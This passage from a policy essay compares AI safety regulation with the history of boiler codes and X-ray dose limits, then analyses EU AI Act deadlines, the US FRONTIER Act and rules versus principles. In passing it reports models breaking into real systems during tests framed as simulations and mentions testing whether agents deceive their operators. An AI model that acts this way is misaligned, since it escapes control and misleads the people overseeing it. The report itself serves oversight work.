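They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation. Their analysis never measures the effect of the research, so it supports this suggestion less well than it supports the 1852 law. Research could also mislead officials. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the failure of a "scientific" safety device that the Treasury introduced on steamboats under the 1852 law, despite resistance from working engineers.

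The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the law. The western-river records imply only about 240 deaths in all of 1852, so the larger figure must cover other waters or other kinds of accident, or be too high.

### Factory boilers

The federal rules did not apply to boilers in factories. In 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring and inspecting boilers. It had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it had a better reason to inspect carefully than the inspectors of 1838, who were paid $5 per inspection. But owners did not have to buy insurance.

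In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and other states began to write their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code. ASME published the code in 1915 as the 1914 edition, and states then made it law.

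The code let an inspector calculate the highest safe pressure for a boiler:

maximum pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × F),

where S is the strength of the steel, t its thickness, E the strength of the riveted joint as a share of solid plate, R the radius of the boiler, and F a safety factor. Take steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, half an inch thick, with a joint 80% as strong as the plate, in a boiler with a radius of 30 inches. With a safety factor of 5, the limit is about 147 pounds per square inch.

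The factor of 5 allowed for hidden flaws, corrosion and what engineers did not yet understand. As steel and inspection improved, ASME lowered it to 4 and later to 3.5, which would let the same boiler run at about 183 and then 210 pounds. An AI regulator could also start with a wide margin and narrow it later, but it has no equivalent of the formula's other terms.

The code's effect on deaths is hard to isolate because states adopted it at different times, electric motors replaced many factory boilers, and welding replaced rivets.

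### X-rays before the roentgen

Within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895, doctors knew that the rays could burn skin. They had no instrument to measure the rays, and some judged a tube's output by holding a hand in the beam until the skin reddened. A limit proposed in 1902 was the smallest daily amount that would visibly fog a photographic plate, about 100 times the American limit of the 1930s.

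In *X-Ray Measurements and Protection, 1913-1964* (1981), a National Bureau of Standards history, the physicist Lauriston Taylor describes how buyers of protective glass during the First World War could not specify what they needed, so they asked only for glass that was "adequate" or "sufficient". The Bureau, the government's measurement laboratory and the predecessor of NIST, compared samples with sheets of lead by seeing how much each let a photographic plate darken. Some of the samples were ordinary window glass. A law that requires "adequate" AI safeguards risks the same problem if nobody can test them.

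In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose" for people who worked with X-rays. He had estimated that staff in shielded rooms received each month about a tenth of the dose that reddens skin, and he saw no injuries among them. He divided that by ten for safety, which gave a limit of a hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed a tenth a year, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the two limits almost agreed. But the dose that reddens skin depends on the patient's complexion, the type of rays and the observer's eyesight. The European Environment Agency notes that the lack of an agreed unit hampered everyone who tried to set protective standards in these years.

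Even the existing units caused confusion. French and German physicists both had a unit called "R", but one German R equalled about 2.25 French ones, and the ratio changed with the wavelength. A doctor who read a French prescription of 500 R as German units would have given the patient more than twice the intended dose.

### Building the unit

Radiologists pushed hard for better X-ray measurement because they were among those harmed. Hundreds of doctors and technicians had died or been severely injured by X-rays during the war, and the profession feared it might have to stop using them. In 1926 Edwin Ernst, a radiologist from St. Louis, was allowed three minutes with the federal budget director and told him that both of them might die of cancer. Ernst had hoped for $60,000 to $70,000 to start an X-ray measurement programme at the Bureau. The programme got $30,000 a year, roughly $550,000 in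 today's money.

Taylor joined the Bureau in July 1927 to run the programme. He inherited an ionisation chamber, in which X-rays knock electrons off air molecules between two charged plates, which collect the charge. His first tests suggested that the chamber's design could make readings wrong by 25%. In 1928 the International Congress of Radiology adopted the roentgen, defined as the amount of X-rays that produces a fixed electric charge in one cubic centimetre of air.

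Two laboratories can use the same definition and still get different results. In 1931 Taylor took a portable chamber to England and Germany to compare it with their national standards. In England, checks of the components turned up several small discrepancies. The largest came from how the British had measured the hole, about eight millimetres wide, that let the beam into their chamber. After corrections, the British and American results agreed to about 1%, and the German and American results agreed even more closely. In the 1950s the National Bureau of Standards found that Taylor's portable chamber had read about 2% low at its highest energies, but by then the error was easy to correct.

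### A useful wrong number

In 1934 an international commission recommended that workers receive no more than 0.2 roentgens a day. An American committee chose 0.1. Some histories date that decision to 1934, while the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) dates it to 1936. Both bodies relied mostly on the absence of visible injuries rather than a measured relationship between dose and disease, so their limits could not account for cancers that appear decades later.

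The American limit allowed about 30 roentgens a year. By 1993 risk estimates, each year of work at that limit would have raised a worker's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer by more than one percentage point. Regulators lowered the annual limit to about 15 in 1949 and 5 in the late 1950s, and in 1990 the international commission recommended an average of 2. Regulators made the 1950s reduction mainly because they feared genetic damage, based on an analysis of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors that proved mistaken. Rising cancer rates among the survivors later gave them a better reason to keep the limit low.

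The 1930s limit of 0.1 roentgens was useful because it ruled out the worst exposures and anyone with the right instrument could check it. At the dose rates common early in the century, a doctor using an X-ray screen could reach that limit in 2 to 17 minutes, so compliance required better shielding or much less time near the beam. Regulators could also tighten the limit later without needing a new way to measure exposure. However, the name "tolerance dose" implied that anything below the limit was harmless. A provisional limit for AI should come with a warning about which harms it doesn't cover.

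### What got the measurements built

Once somebody paid for it, the technical work went fairly quickly. The Franklin Institute spent about five years on its experiments, Taylor needed four to reach agreement with the European laboratories, and ASME took four to write its code. Most of the delay came before or after that work. X-rays had been injuring people for three decades before the Bureau got its $30,000, and Congress didn't order a pressure test until 16 years after the Franklin Institute finished.

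A legal duty can create a market for instruments. The 1852 law required steamboats to carry steam gauges, and Langlois and colleagues count about 30 American patents for such gauges between 1850 and 1860, and almost none earlier. The 1838 law had created paid work for inspectors, but none of its requirements called for a better instrument.

The roentgen, in contrast, was developed without a legal duty, since federal agencies did not control radiation exposure until the 1950s. Radiologists wanted it to protect themselves and treat patients accurately. AI developers also want some measurements, such as tests that show customers how capable their models are. But they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk. Public money or legal duties have to make up for that.

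Accident records also helped. Insurers could learn from the wreckage and death counts that explosions left, but AI developers have only near misses to study.

### Who is doing this work for AI?

The closest American equivalent of Taylor's group is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took over from the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2025. Congress had allowed the earlier institute up to $10 million for 2024. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorise $100 million for each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI charge fees to licensed auditors and large developers. Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million. That amount is well over 100 times what the X-ray programme received, even after adjusting for inflation.

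The draft spreads that money across 27 duties for CAISI, one of which is to catalogue existing AI metrics and test whether they work. Others include licensing auditors and listing occupations that need training. The section that creates CAISI would expire after three years, a year less than Taylor needed to get three laboratories to agree on a much simpler measurement.

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would also bar CAISI from publishing information that a company shared with it unless the company agreed, and would bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would probably share more under these terms. But outside scientists could not check results that depended on the information, and CAISI might learn of a danger without being able to use the evidence against the company that supplied it.

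In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a larger federal role in AI safety testing. Under her plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would test them continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A committee aide suggested that officials with national security expertise could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. The plan would create steady demand for tests, as the 1852 law did for gauges, but it has no bill text yet and leaves penalties to be decided later.

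Britain's AISI is better established, with funding of about £66 million a year in 2025. It tests models and publishes Inspect, free software that other laboratories use to run evaluations. Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its own institute in 2024, and Japan, Singapore and several other countries have similar bodies. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which several countries tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. This was AI's nearest equivalent to Taylor's trip to Europe, though the institutes were comparing methods and had no agreed unit to check.

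### How far does the comparison hold?

Boilers changed slowly enough for engineers to learn how to test them. Langlois and colleagues report that the western steamboat engine had reached its developed form by the end of the 1830s, and later changes were mostly gradual. X-rays do not change at all, but AI developers would release several generations of models in the four years that Taylor's work took. A test that suited the first generation might be useless for the last. Standards bodies should therefore put more effort into procedures for building and checking tests, which could outlast any particular set of questions.

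The Franklin Institute could obtain a boiler and blow it up, and Taylor could buy X-ray tubes, but an AI institute needs a developer's permission, and often its help, to test an unreleased model. The early researchers also published their methods and results, which let others find mistakes like the one in the British chamber. Publishing an AI test can make it less reliable, and the details of a test about biological weapons could also help criminals.

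AI testers have one advantage over the boiler engineers, who had to destroy a boiler to find out exactly how strong it was. A laboratory can make identical copies of a model and run each of them thousands of times. Copies could also serve as a common reference, as radium samples once did. Before physicists had a general unit of radiation, Marie Curie prepared a sealed sample of pure radium chloride, and national laboratories kept their own samples to measure radium against. AI laboratories could use an old open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, in the same way. If two laboratories ran the same test on it and got different scores, they would know the difference came from their methods.

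A reference model would not show that the test measured the right thing. Doctors could use the roentgen to measure how much radiation a person had received, but linking that dose to cancer took decades of data on people harmed by radiation. Within a few years, AI laboratories could probably agree on how often a defined attack gets past a model's safeguards, but nobody should want to link that rate to catastrophes in the same way, because doing so would require data from actual catastrophes.

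## Should duties start only when standards are ready?

Tests and technical standards can take years to develop, so a legislature may want to pass a safety duty now but delay its start until companies have a way to show they comply. It can do this with a contingent deadline, which ties the start date to an event such as the publication of a technical standard. If the event might never happen, the legislature can add a backstop date, on which the duty starts anyway. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a contingent deadline with a backstop for part of the AI Act, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act has a contingent deadline without a backstop.

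### How the AI Act relies on standards

The European argument was about "high-risk" AI systems rather than frontier models. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An engineer building software to rank job applicants can't tell from the word "appropriate" how many errors are too many.

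Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, whose experts write the standard. The Commission checks the result against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. Companies may show compliance in some other way, but this usually costs more.

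The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a committee that two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had set up in June 2021.

### Why the standards were late

JTC 21 was supposed to finish by August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. He adds that the Commission requested standards in areas with no existing state of the art. A committee can normally write down what good engineers already do, but JTC 21 had to work out some of the practice itself.

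Adopting existing international standards solved only part of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, but the Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft was well received in public consultation, the standards bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

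The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, almost a year after the whole set had been due. It covers quality management, or how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks of the set, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October. But a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. A standard about company procedures probably came first because writing one doesn't require measuring a model's behaviour.

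If a duty starts only when a set of standards is ready, its start date will usually depend on the slowest one. If each of ten standards had an independent 90% chance of being ready by a given day, the chance of all ten being ready would be only 35%. Delays within one committee tend to occur together, so the real figure is somewhat higher, but a legislature that expects every standard to be on time is still likely to be disappointed.

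### The Commission's trigger

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. In the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, the Commission proposed to start them only after it had decided that enough support for compliance was available. Companies would then get a grace period of 6 months for Annex III systems or 12 months for Annex I systems. The backstop dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For each group,

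start = the earlier of (decision + grace period) and the backstop date.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

An early decision brings both dates forward by nine months or more. With the late decision, the grace periods would run until April and October 2028, but the backstop dates come first, so suppliers of Annex III systems get two months' notice instead of six. A decision after 2 June 2027 could not have changed the Annex III date.

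The Commission argued that without standards and guidance, compliance would cost far more than expected and the duties might not take effect properly. It also noted that many countries had been late setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports the Commission's estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

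The Commission defined "available" loosely. It could count harmonised standards, its own specifications or its own guidelines, and the proposal did not specify how many of these it needed. It could have started the duties with only guidelines in place, or waited for the last of the standards. The trigger also did not depend on national authorities being in place, although their absence was one reason for the delay. The duties could therefore have started in a country where nobody was ready to enforce them.

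The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But postponing the duties to a fixed date was an obvious alternative, and Parliament and the Council adopted it eight months later.

### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

Business groups disagreed about when the duties should start. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small companies, thought the start dates had to be linked to standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two the Commission had offered as backstops. The consumer organisation BEUC was worried about any delay.

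Parliament voted on its amendments in March 2026 (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), and the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July. It drops the trigger and sets the start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble accepts the Commission's explanation of why the original date had become unworkable. The Commission is still responsible for getting the standards and guidance ready in time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays", but the duties start on the set dates even if it is late.

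Parliament and the Council fixed the start dates at the Commission's old backstops, which ruled out an earlier start. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, so under the trigger the Annex III duties could have begun in late January 2027 at the earliest, about ten months before the fixed date. The actual delay is probably shorter, because CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission still had to review them. It seems reasonable to give up a few months for a date that companies can plan around.

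However, the change itself created uncertainty. For eight months after the proposal, companies knew the duties would probably be postponed, but the August 2026 date remained the law. The Spanish law firm Garrigues notes in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that publication came "at the very last minute". The new law took effect six days before the old deadline. Companies that had spent money to meet that deadline were worse off than those that had done nothing because they correctly guessed it would move.

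### The FRONTIER Act's missing backstop

Section 5(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The start date for each developer is

start = the later of (first suitable licence + 1 year) and (the day the developer qualifies as "very large" + 90 days).

A licence is suitable if the verifier has the capacity to take on a client. Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027 and the Department of Commerce issues the first suitable licence on 1 October 2027. A developer that is already very large must hire a verifier by 1 October 2028. One that reaches that size on 1 September 2028 has until 30 November to hire one. If the department never issues a suitable licence, the duty never starts.

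Under the European formula, the duty starts on the earlier of two dates, so it will always start, though perhaps before anyone is ready. The American formula uses the later date, so no developer has to hire a verifier that doesn't exist, but the duty may never start.

This could happen without bad faith. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No current evaluation can support a finding that strong. An official who takes the words literally may refuse every applicant, so making the scheme work will require reading them loosely.

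Several other provisions look as if they might solve the problem, but none of those in sections 3 to 7 does:

- Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing regulations, with no deadline for licensing anyone under them.
- Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment "at any time", but the bill defines an assessment as a review by a licensed verifier.
- Section 7 requires a yearly report to Congress on the market for verifiers, including how many have licences. This would make a failure visible, but Congress would have to pass another law to fix it.

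A rejected applicant could go to court, and a judge might order the Under Secretary to stop delaying a decision. A judge is much less likely to order the Under Secretary to find a plan adequate.

The largest developers would still face outside compliance audits under section 4, starting a year after enactment, whether or not anyone has a licence. But a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan and does not have to judge whether the plan is good enough. States could not easily fill this gap, because the bill would also stop them from imposing their own auditing duties for catastrophic risk.

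The bill could add a backstop with one more clause, starting the duty one year after the first suitable licence or two years after enactment, whichever came first. It could keep the 90 days for developers that qualify later. It would also have to cover the case where the backstop date arrives before any verifier has a licence. The bill could then let developers hire any assessor that meets the conditions for compliance auditors, who must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer.

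### Who controls the trigger, and what do companies do meanwhile?

When a deadline depends on an event, whoever controls the event has power over the deadline. In Europe that would have been mainly the Commission, which could expect lobbying from both sides over when to declare the support tools ready. The standards committee, JTC 21, would also have had some influence. Its members include industry experts as well as academics and civil society groups, and an expert whose employer would rather avoid the duty gains from every extra round of discussion. This could cause delay even if everyone acts honestly, because a committee that works by consensus can always find another point worth discussing.

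If duties start only when standards are ready, they could be delayed for a long time unless there is also a latest start date. Smith mentions that the revision of Europe's cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, even though cement changes more slowly than AI.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary controls when the duty takes effect, because the one-year deadline runs from the licensing of a verifier. An administration that dislikes the duty could block it without asking Congress to repeal it, by leaving applications unanswered or finding fault with each one. A supportive administration could license a weak verifier just to start the one-year period. Every very large developer would then need a verifier by the deadline, even if the only licensed one could handle just one client.

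The bill may also discourage the investment that its duty depends on. A new verifier has to hire scarce experts and prove its independence from the AI industry before it can get a licence, but developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the first licence is issued. Investors may not want to pay for this when they cannot know whether the duty will ever start. A backstop date would give them some assurance of customers, as the steamboat law of 1852 did for gauge makers.

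Companies subject to a contingent duty don't know when to start preparing. Suppose a company needs ten months to prepare an Annex III system and the grace period is six. To be ready on time, it has to begin four months before an announcement whose date it can't know. If it begins too early, it may build its system around a draft standard that later changes. Waiting will make it late, but many competitors will be late too, and together they can argue that the industry isn't ready.

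An unknown start date can also encourage companies to rush products out. Under the AI Act, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale on 1 December 2027 can avoid duties that apply to a rival launched two days later. Each month of delay exempts more products. The same exemption would matter less for frontier models because developers modify them so often, provided that a regulator and developers could agree on what counts as a significant change.

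### What if the date arrives before the standards?

The weakness of a fixed date is that several standards may still be missing in December 2027. According to the final EU law's own preamble, authorities in different countries would then interpret the duties differently. Compliance would also cost more, especially for small companies that cannot afford specialist lawyers.

Companies could still comply if duties started before standards were ready. Makers of radio equipment had to plan for EU cybersecurity duties before any harmonised standard covered them. Smith recounts that, until a standard arrived in 2025, nearly all of them expected to pay an outside body to assess their products instead of doing it themselves. This option was expensive, but it did not depend on a standards committee finishing on time. Outside assessment works less well for frontier models, because the assessor lacks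 reliable tests just as the developer does.

As another fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, and no suitable standard is on its way. A system that meets a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity. Once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements, the Commission must withdraw the specification. EU institutions have also been working on common specifications in six other product laws (Council of the European Union (2026)).

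The Commission can use common specifications to break a deadlock, because it does not need a consensus among hundreds of experts. The threat of common specifications may also persuade a slow committee to finish. The Commission could specify which records a company must keep or how many times it must run a test, but it would be as unsure as JTC 21 about what level of robustness is enough, because nobody knows. In July 2026, almost a year after the standards were due, the legislators listed common specifications among the things not yet available.

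A more promising remedy is to postpone only the duties that need a standard. The EU postponed all the main high-risk requirements together, so the duty to keep logs is delayed along with the duty to be accurate. Even the duty to have a quality management system will not start until December 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after EN 18286 took effect. A single date lets companies redesign their procedures once, but until then people affected by these systems lose protections that never depended on the missing measurements. The FRONTIER Act is better designed in this respect, because its framework, audit and incident-reporting duties do not wait for a licence.

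A legislature can also start a duty on time and delay the fines. The EU did this for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Developers' duties began in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, and the Commission got its enforcement powers a year later. In the meantime, developers could follow a voluntary code of practice, which shows how to comply but gives no presumption of conformity. Regulators can learn from a year of reports and plans before they have to penalise anyone, though a company that expects no fine may do the minimum.

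### When dates keep moving

Every postponement makes the next date harder to believe. Suppose that preparing for a duty costs a company €1 million, and being unprepared when it starts would cost €4 million in fines and lost sales. If the date moves, the company's preparations are wasted because the standards will have changed. The company should prepare if

chance that the date holds × €4 million > €1 million,

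which means that it must think the date at least 25% likely to hold. One postponement may lower its estimate from 90% to 60%, which makes no difference to the decision. After two or three more, the company may stop preparing. If most of its competitors do the same, legislators will face an industry that cannot comply, and they will probably postpone the duty again.

A backstop date is open to the same doubt, because the legislature that set it can move it. The EU's new dates are already 16 and 12 months later than the originals, and companies will be watching in 2027 to see whether the standards arrive. Legislators can make a date more believable by publishing the fallback in advance, so that they don't have to choose between an unworkable duty and another delay if a standard is missing.

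If regulators must postpone a duty, they can impose a weaker one in the meantime, as the EPA did with its interim emission limits in 1973. Companies that have prepared then get some return on their investment, and the others have to start preparing without delay.

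## Can the law state a broad principle and fill in the details later?

A legislature can impose a broad duty without waiting for a technical standard. A motorway law, for example, can set a limit of 70 miles an hour or require drivers to go at a reasonable speed. Legislators could pass the reasonable-speed law before anybody had studied which speeds were dangerous, but drivers, police and judges would then have to work out what "reasonable" meant. A duty to make AI models reasonably safe leaves developers and regulators with the same job and much less experience to draw on.

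### What precision costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that rules and principles differ mainly in when their details are worked out. Rules cost more to write because officials have to settle the details in advance. Principles cost more to apply because each company pays lawyers to predict how the principle will be interpreted, and a judge may later have to repeat that work. A rule is usually the better choice for something that happens often, and a principle for something rare and varied.

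Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed rule for testing models costs $6 million more to research and write than a principle, but saves $500,000 in expert advice and argument at each release. It pays for itself after 12 releases. If developers release 20 models a year, that takes about seven months. But if the test goes out of date after six months, it has covered only 10 releases, and the principle would have been cheaper. In general, the rule is cheaper if

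releases per year × years the rule stays useful > extra cost of writing it / saving per release.

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) adds that a clear rule can fit its purpose badly. American airline pilots then had to retire at 60. Everyone could understand that rule, but it grounded healthy pilots and let some unhealthy younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" would fit the purpose better, but pilots could not tell in advance whether it applied to them. The computing thresholds in AI laws resemble the age limit because they are easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

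Neither cost comparison covers where the details of a principle will come from. Courts worked out what "reasonable care" means for drivers by judging thousands of collisions. AI catastrophes will probably be far too rare for courts to do the same, so a regulator would have to develop the details by reviewing ordinary releases.

### A proposal to start with principles

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose a way to choose how specific each AI safety requirement should be. They treat specificity as a scale and consider three levels of law, each adding detail to the one above it: statutes, regulations and technical standards. The right level of detail varies between requirements, so a law can be specific about reporting and vague about testing.

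They use four questions to set the greatest precision a requirement can bear:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Does anyone know which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do companies' interests match the public's?

When deciding who should write the details, policymakers should also ask who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating, whose incentives fit the law's purpose, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it. A standards committee might have the most expertise and still be a poor choice if industry dominated it and cared mainly about cutting costs.

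Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government list. They think regulators can already specify what developers should report, because the useful categories of information are fairly clear. They recommend keeping the rules on evaluations abstract at all three levels, even in technical standards. They describe evaluation as "more art than science", and elicitation is especially hard to standardise because the best technique can differ from one model to the next. A developer's own staff usually know which techniques work on its model.

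The vaguest version of an evaluation duty would require "adequate" testing methods. A slightly more specific one would list the kinds of capability to test and require that outsiders be involved and that the results inform the release decision. The most specific would prescribe the whole testing regime, which Schuett and colleagues consider premature.

They make three recommendations. Legislators should first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and set specific rules where these are already possible. Regulators and independent experts, with access to information and the power to correct bad practice, should then closely monitor how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.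 Finally, governments should urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge improves, more of the principles should become rules.

Schuett and colleagues give car crash testing as an example of regulation by principle, because carmakers can choose how to meet a safety objective. They have this choice because the test is exact. American regulators had to specify the crash test dummy's neck before a court would let them enforce the requirement. A developer told to make its model "safe and secure" could also choose how to do it, but there would be no comparable test of whether the model met the requirement.

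### Do the assumptions still hold?

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true: models have since broken into real systems during tests that they were told were simulations |
| B. Many safety practices are new | True of evaluations; less true of incident reporting and safety plans, which three states have written into law |
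| C. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Partly true: outsiders have built good tests, but often need developers' models and tools |
| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Less true in Britain, where AISI runs its own evaluations, but it still depends on developers for access |
| F. Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful when a developer's evidence is a clean test result |
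| G. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies; less certain for smaller ones |

Some executives now seem to want more caution than the market allows. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that AI-related shares fell on 14 September 2026 after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. This is compatible with assumption D, since an executive who wants the whole industry to slow down may be unwilling to slow down alone.

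Assumption F matters most. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and an assessor can see that a developer stopped testing too early or ignored a known attack. But suppose a safety case reports that 50 experts spent a month trying to get weapons advice from a model and failed. To accept it, the assessor has to judge whether a better team would have succeeded, and that takes the same knowledge an official would need to write a good testing rule. Regulators can therefore reject bad safety cases more confidently than they can approve good ones.

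Assumption D also creates a problem for the proposal. A principle lets developers decide first what safety requires, although their interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict could favour either principles or rules, because companies may abuse the freedom of a principle or look for loopholes in a rule. Their answer depends on close supervision, so a legislature that adopted the principles without the supervision would have a much weaker version of the proposal.

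Rules can also become less precise over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. However, early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies they supervise.

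### What would a regulator have to prove?

The wording of a principle determines who has to prove what. Suppose a model passes every known test for help with biological weapons. Eight months after its release, attackers get useful help from it using a method nobody had tried, and 200 people die.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To prove a breach, the European Commission would have to establish which protocols were the best available at the time and show that the provider had used worse ones. This may be difficult because standardising a protocol takes time, so standardised protocols are seldom the newest. The developer in the example ran every known test, so it probably complied.

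Article 55 also requires providers to "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks, but does not say how far they must go. The Commission could argue that a careful company would have watched for suspicious use regardless of what the tests found. To impose a fine, it would also have to show that the breach was intentional or negligent.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill calls for weighing a model's "anticipated" benefits against its catastrophic risk. The word "anticipated" suggests that officials should judge the benefits by what people expected before the disaster. After so many clean tests, the expected risk would have looked small, and the model would probably have met the standard. An official who disagreed would have to estimate both the probability of the attack and the value of everything else the model was likely to do. Even if the official concluded that the model fell short,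 that alone would not lead to a fine.

Because the definition compares totals, it can also let a developer offset danger with usefulness instead of taking an obvious, inexpensive precaution. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion, and a safeguard costing $10 million would halve that loss. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already outweigh the risk. A model with the same risk but benefits of only $8 billion would fail.

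In September 2026, a group of senators discussed a different principle, a "duty of care". The negotiators included the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the duty would make companies design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen added that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products.

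Nobody had published the bill's text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and President Trump suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. But the two descriptions of the duty would lead to very different cases. If the law only required a company to aim to prevent a catastrophe, the government would have to show that the company had not really tried. The developer in the example could answer with its test records and would almost certainly win.

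If the law required reasonable steps, those records would help but might not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A judge could likewise find that every known AI test was inadequate and that a reasonable developer would have released the model more gradually. The secretary's power to request proof would make the developer produce its evidence, but it is unclear who would lose if that evidence were inconclusive.

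The law can state a broad principle and fill in the details later, as Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 shows. It requires employers to protect workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A prosecutor has to show that the employer exposed people to a material risk, and the employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove harm. In a 1993 case against London's Science Museum, it was enough that dangerous bacteria could have escaped from the museum's cooling system, without evidence that any had.

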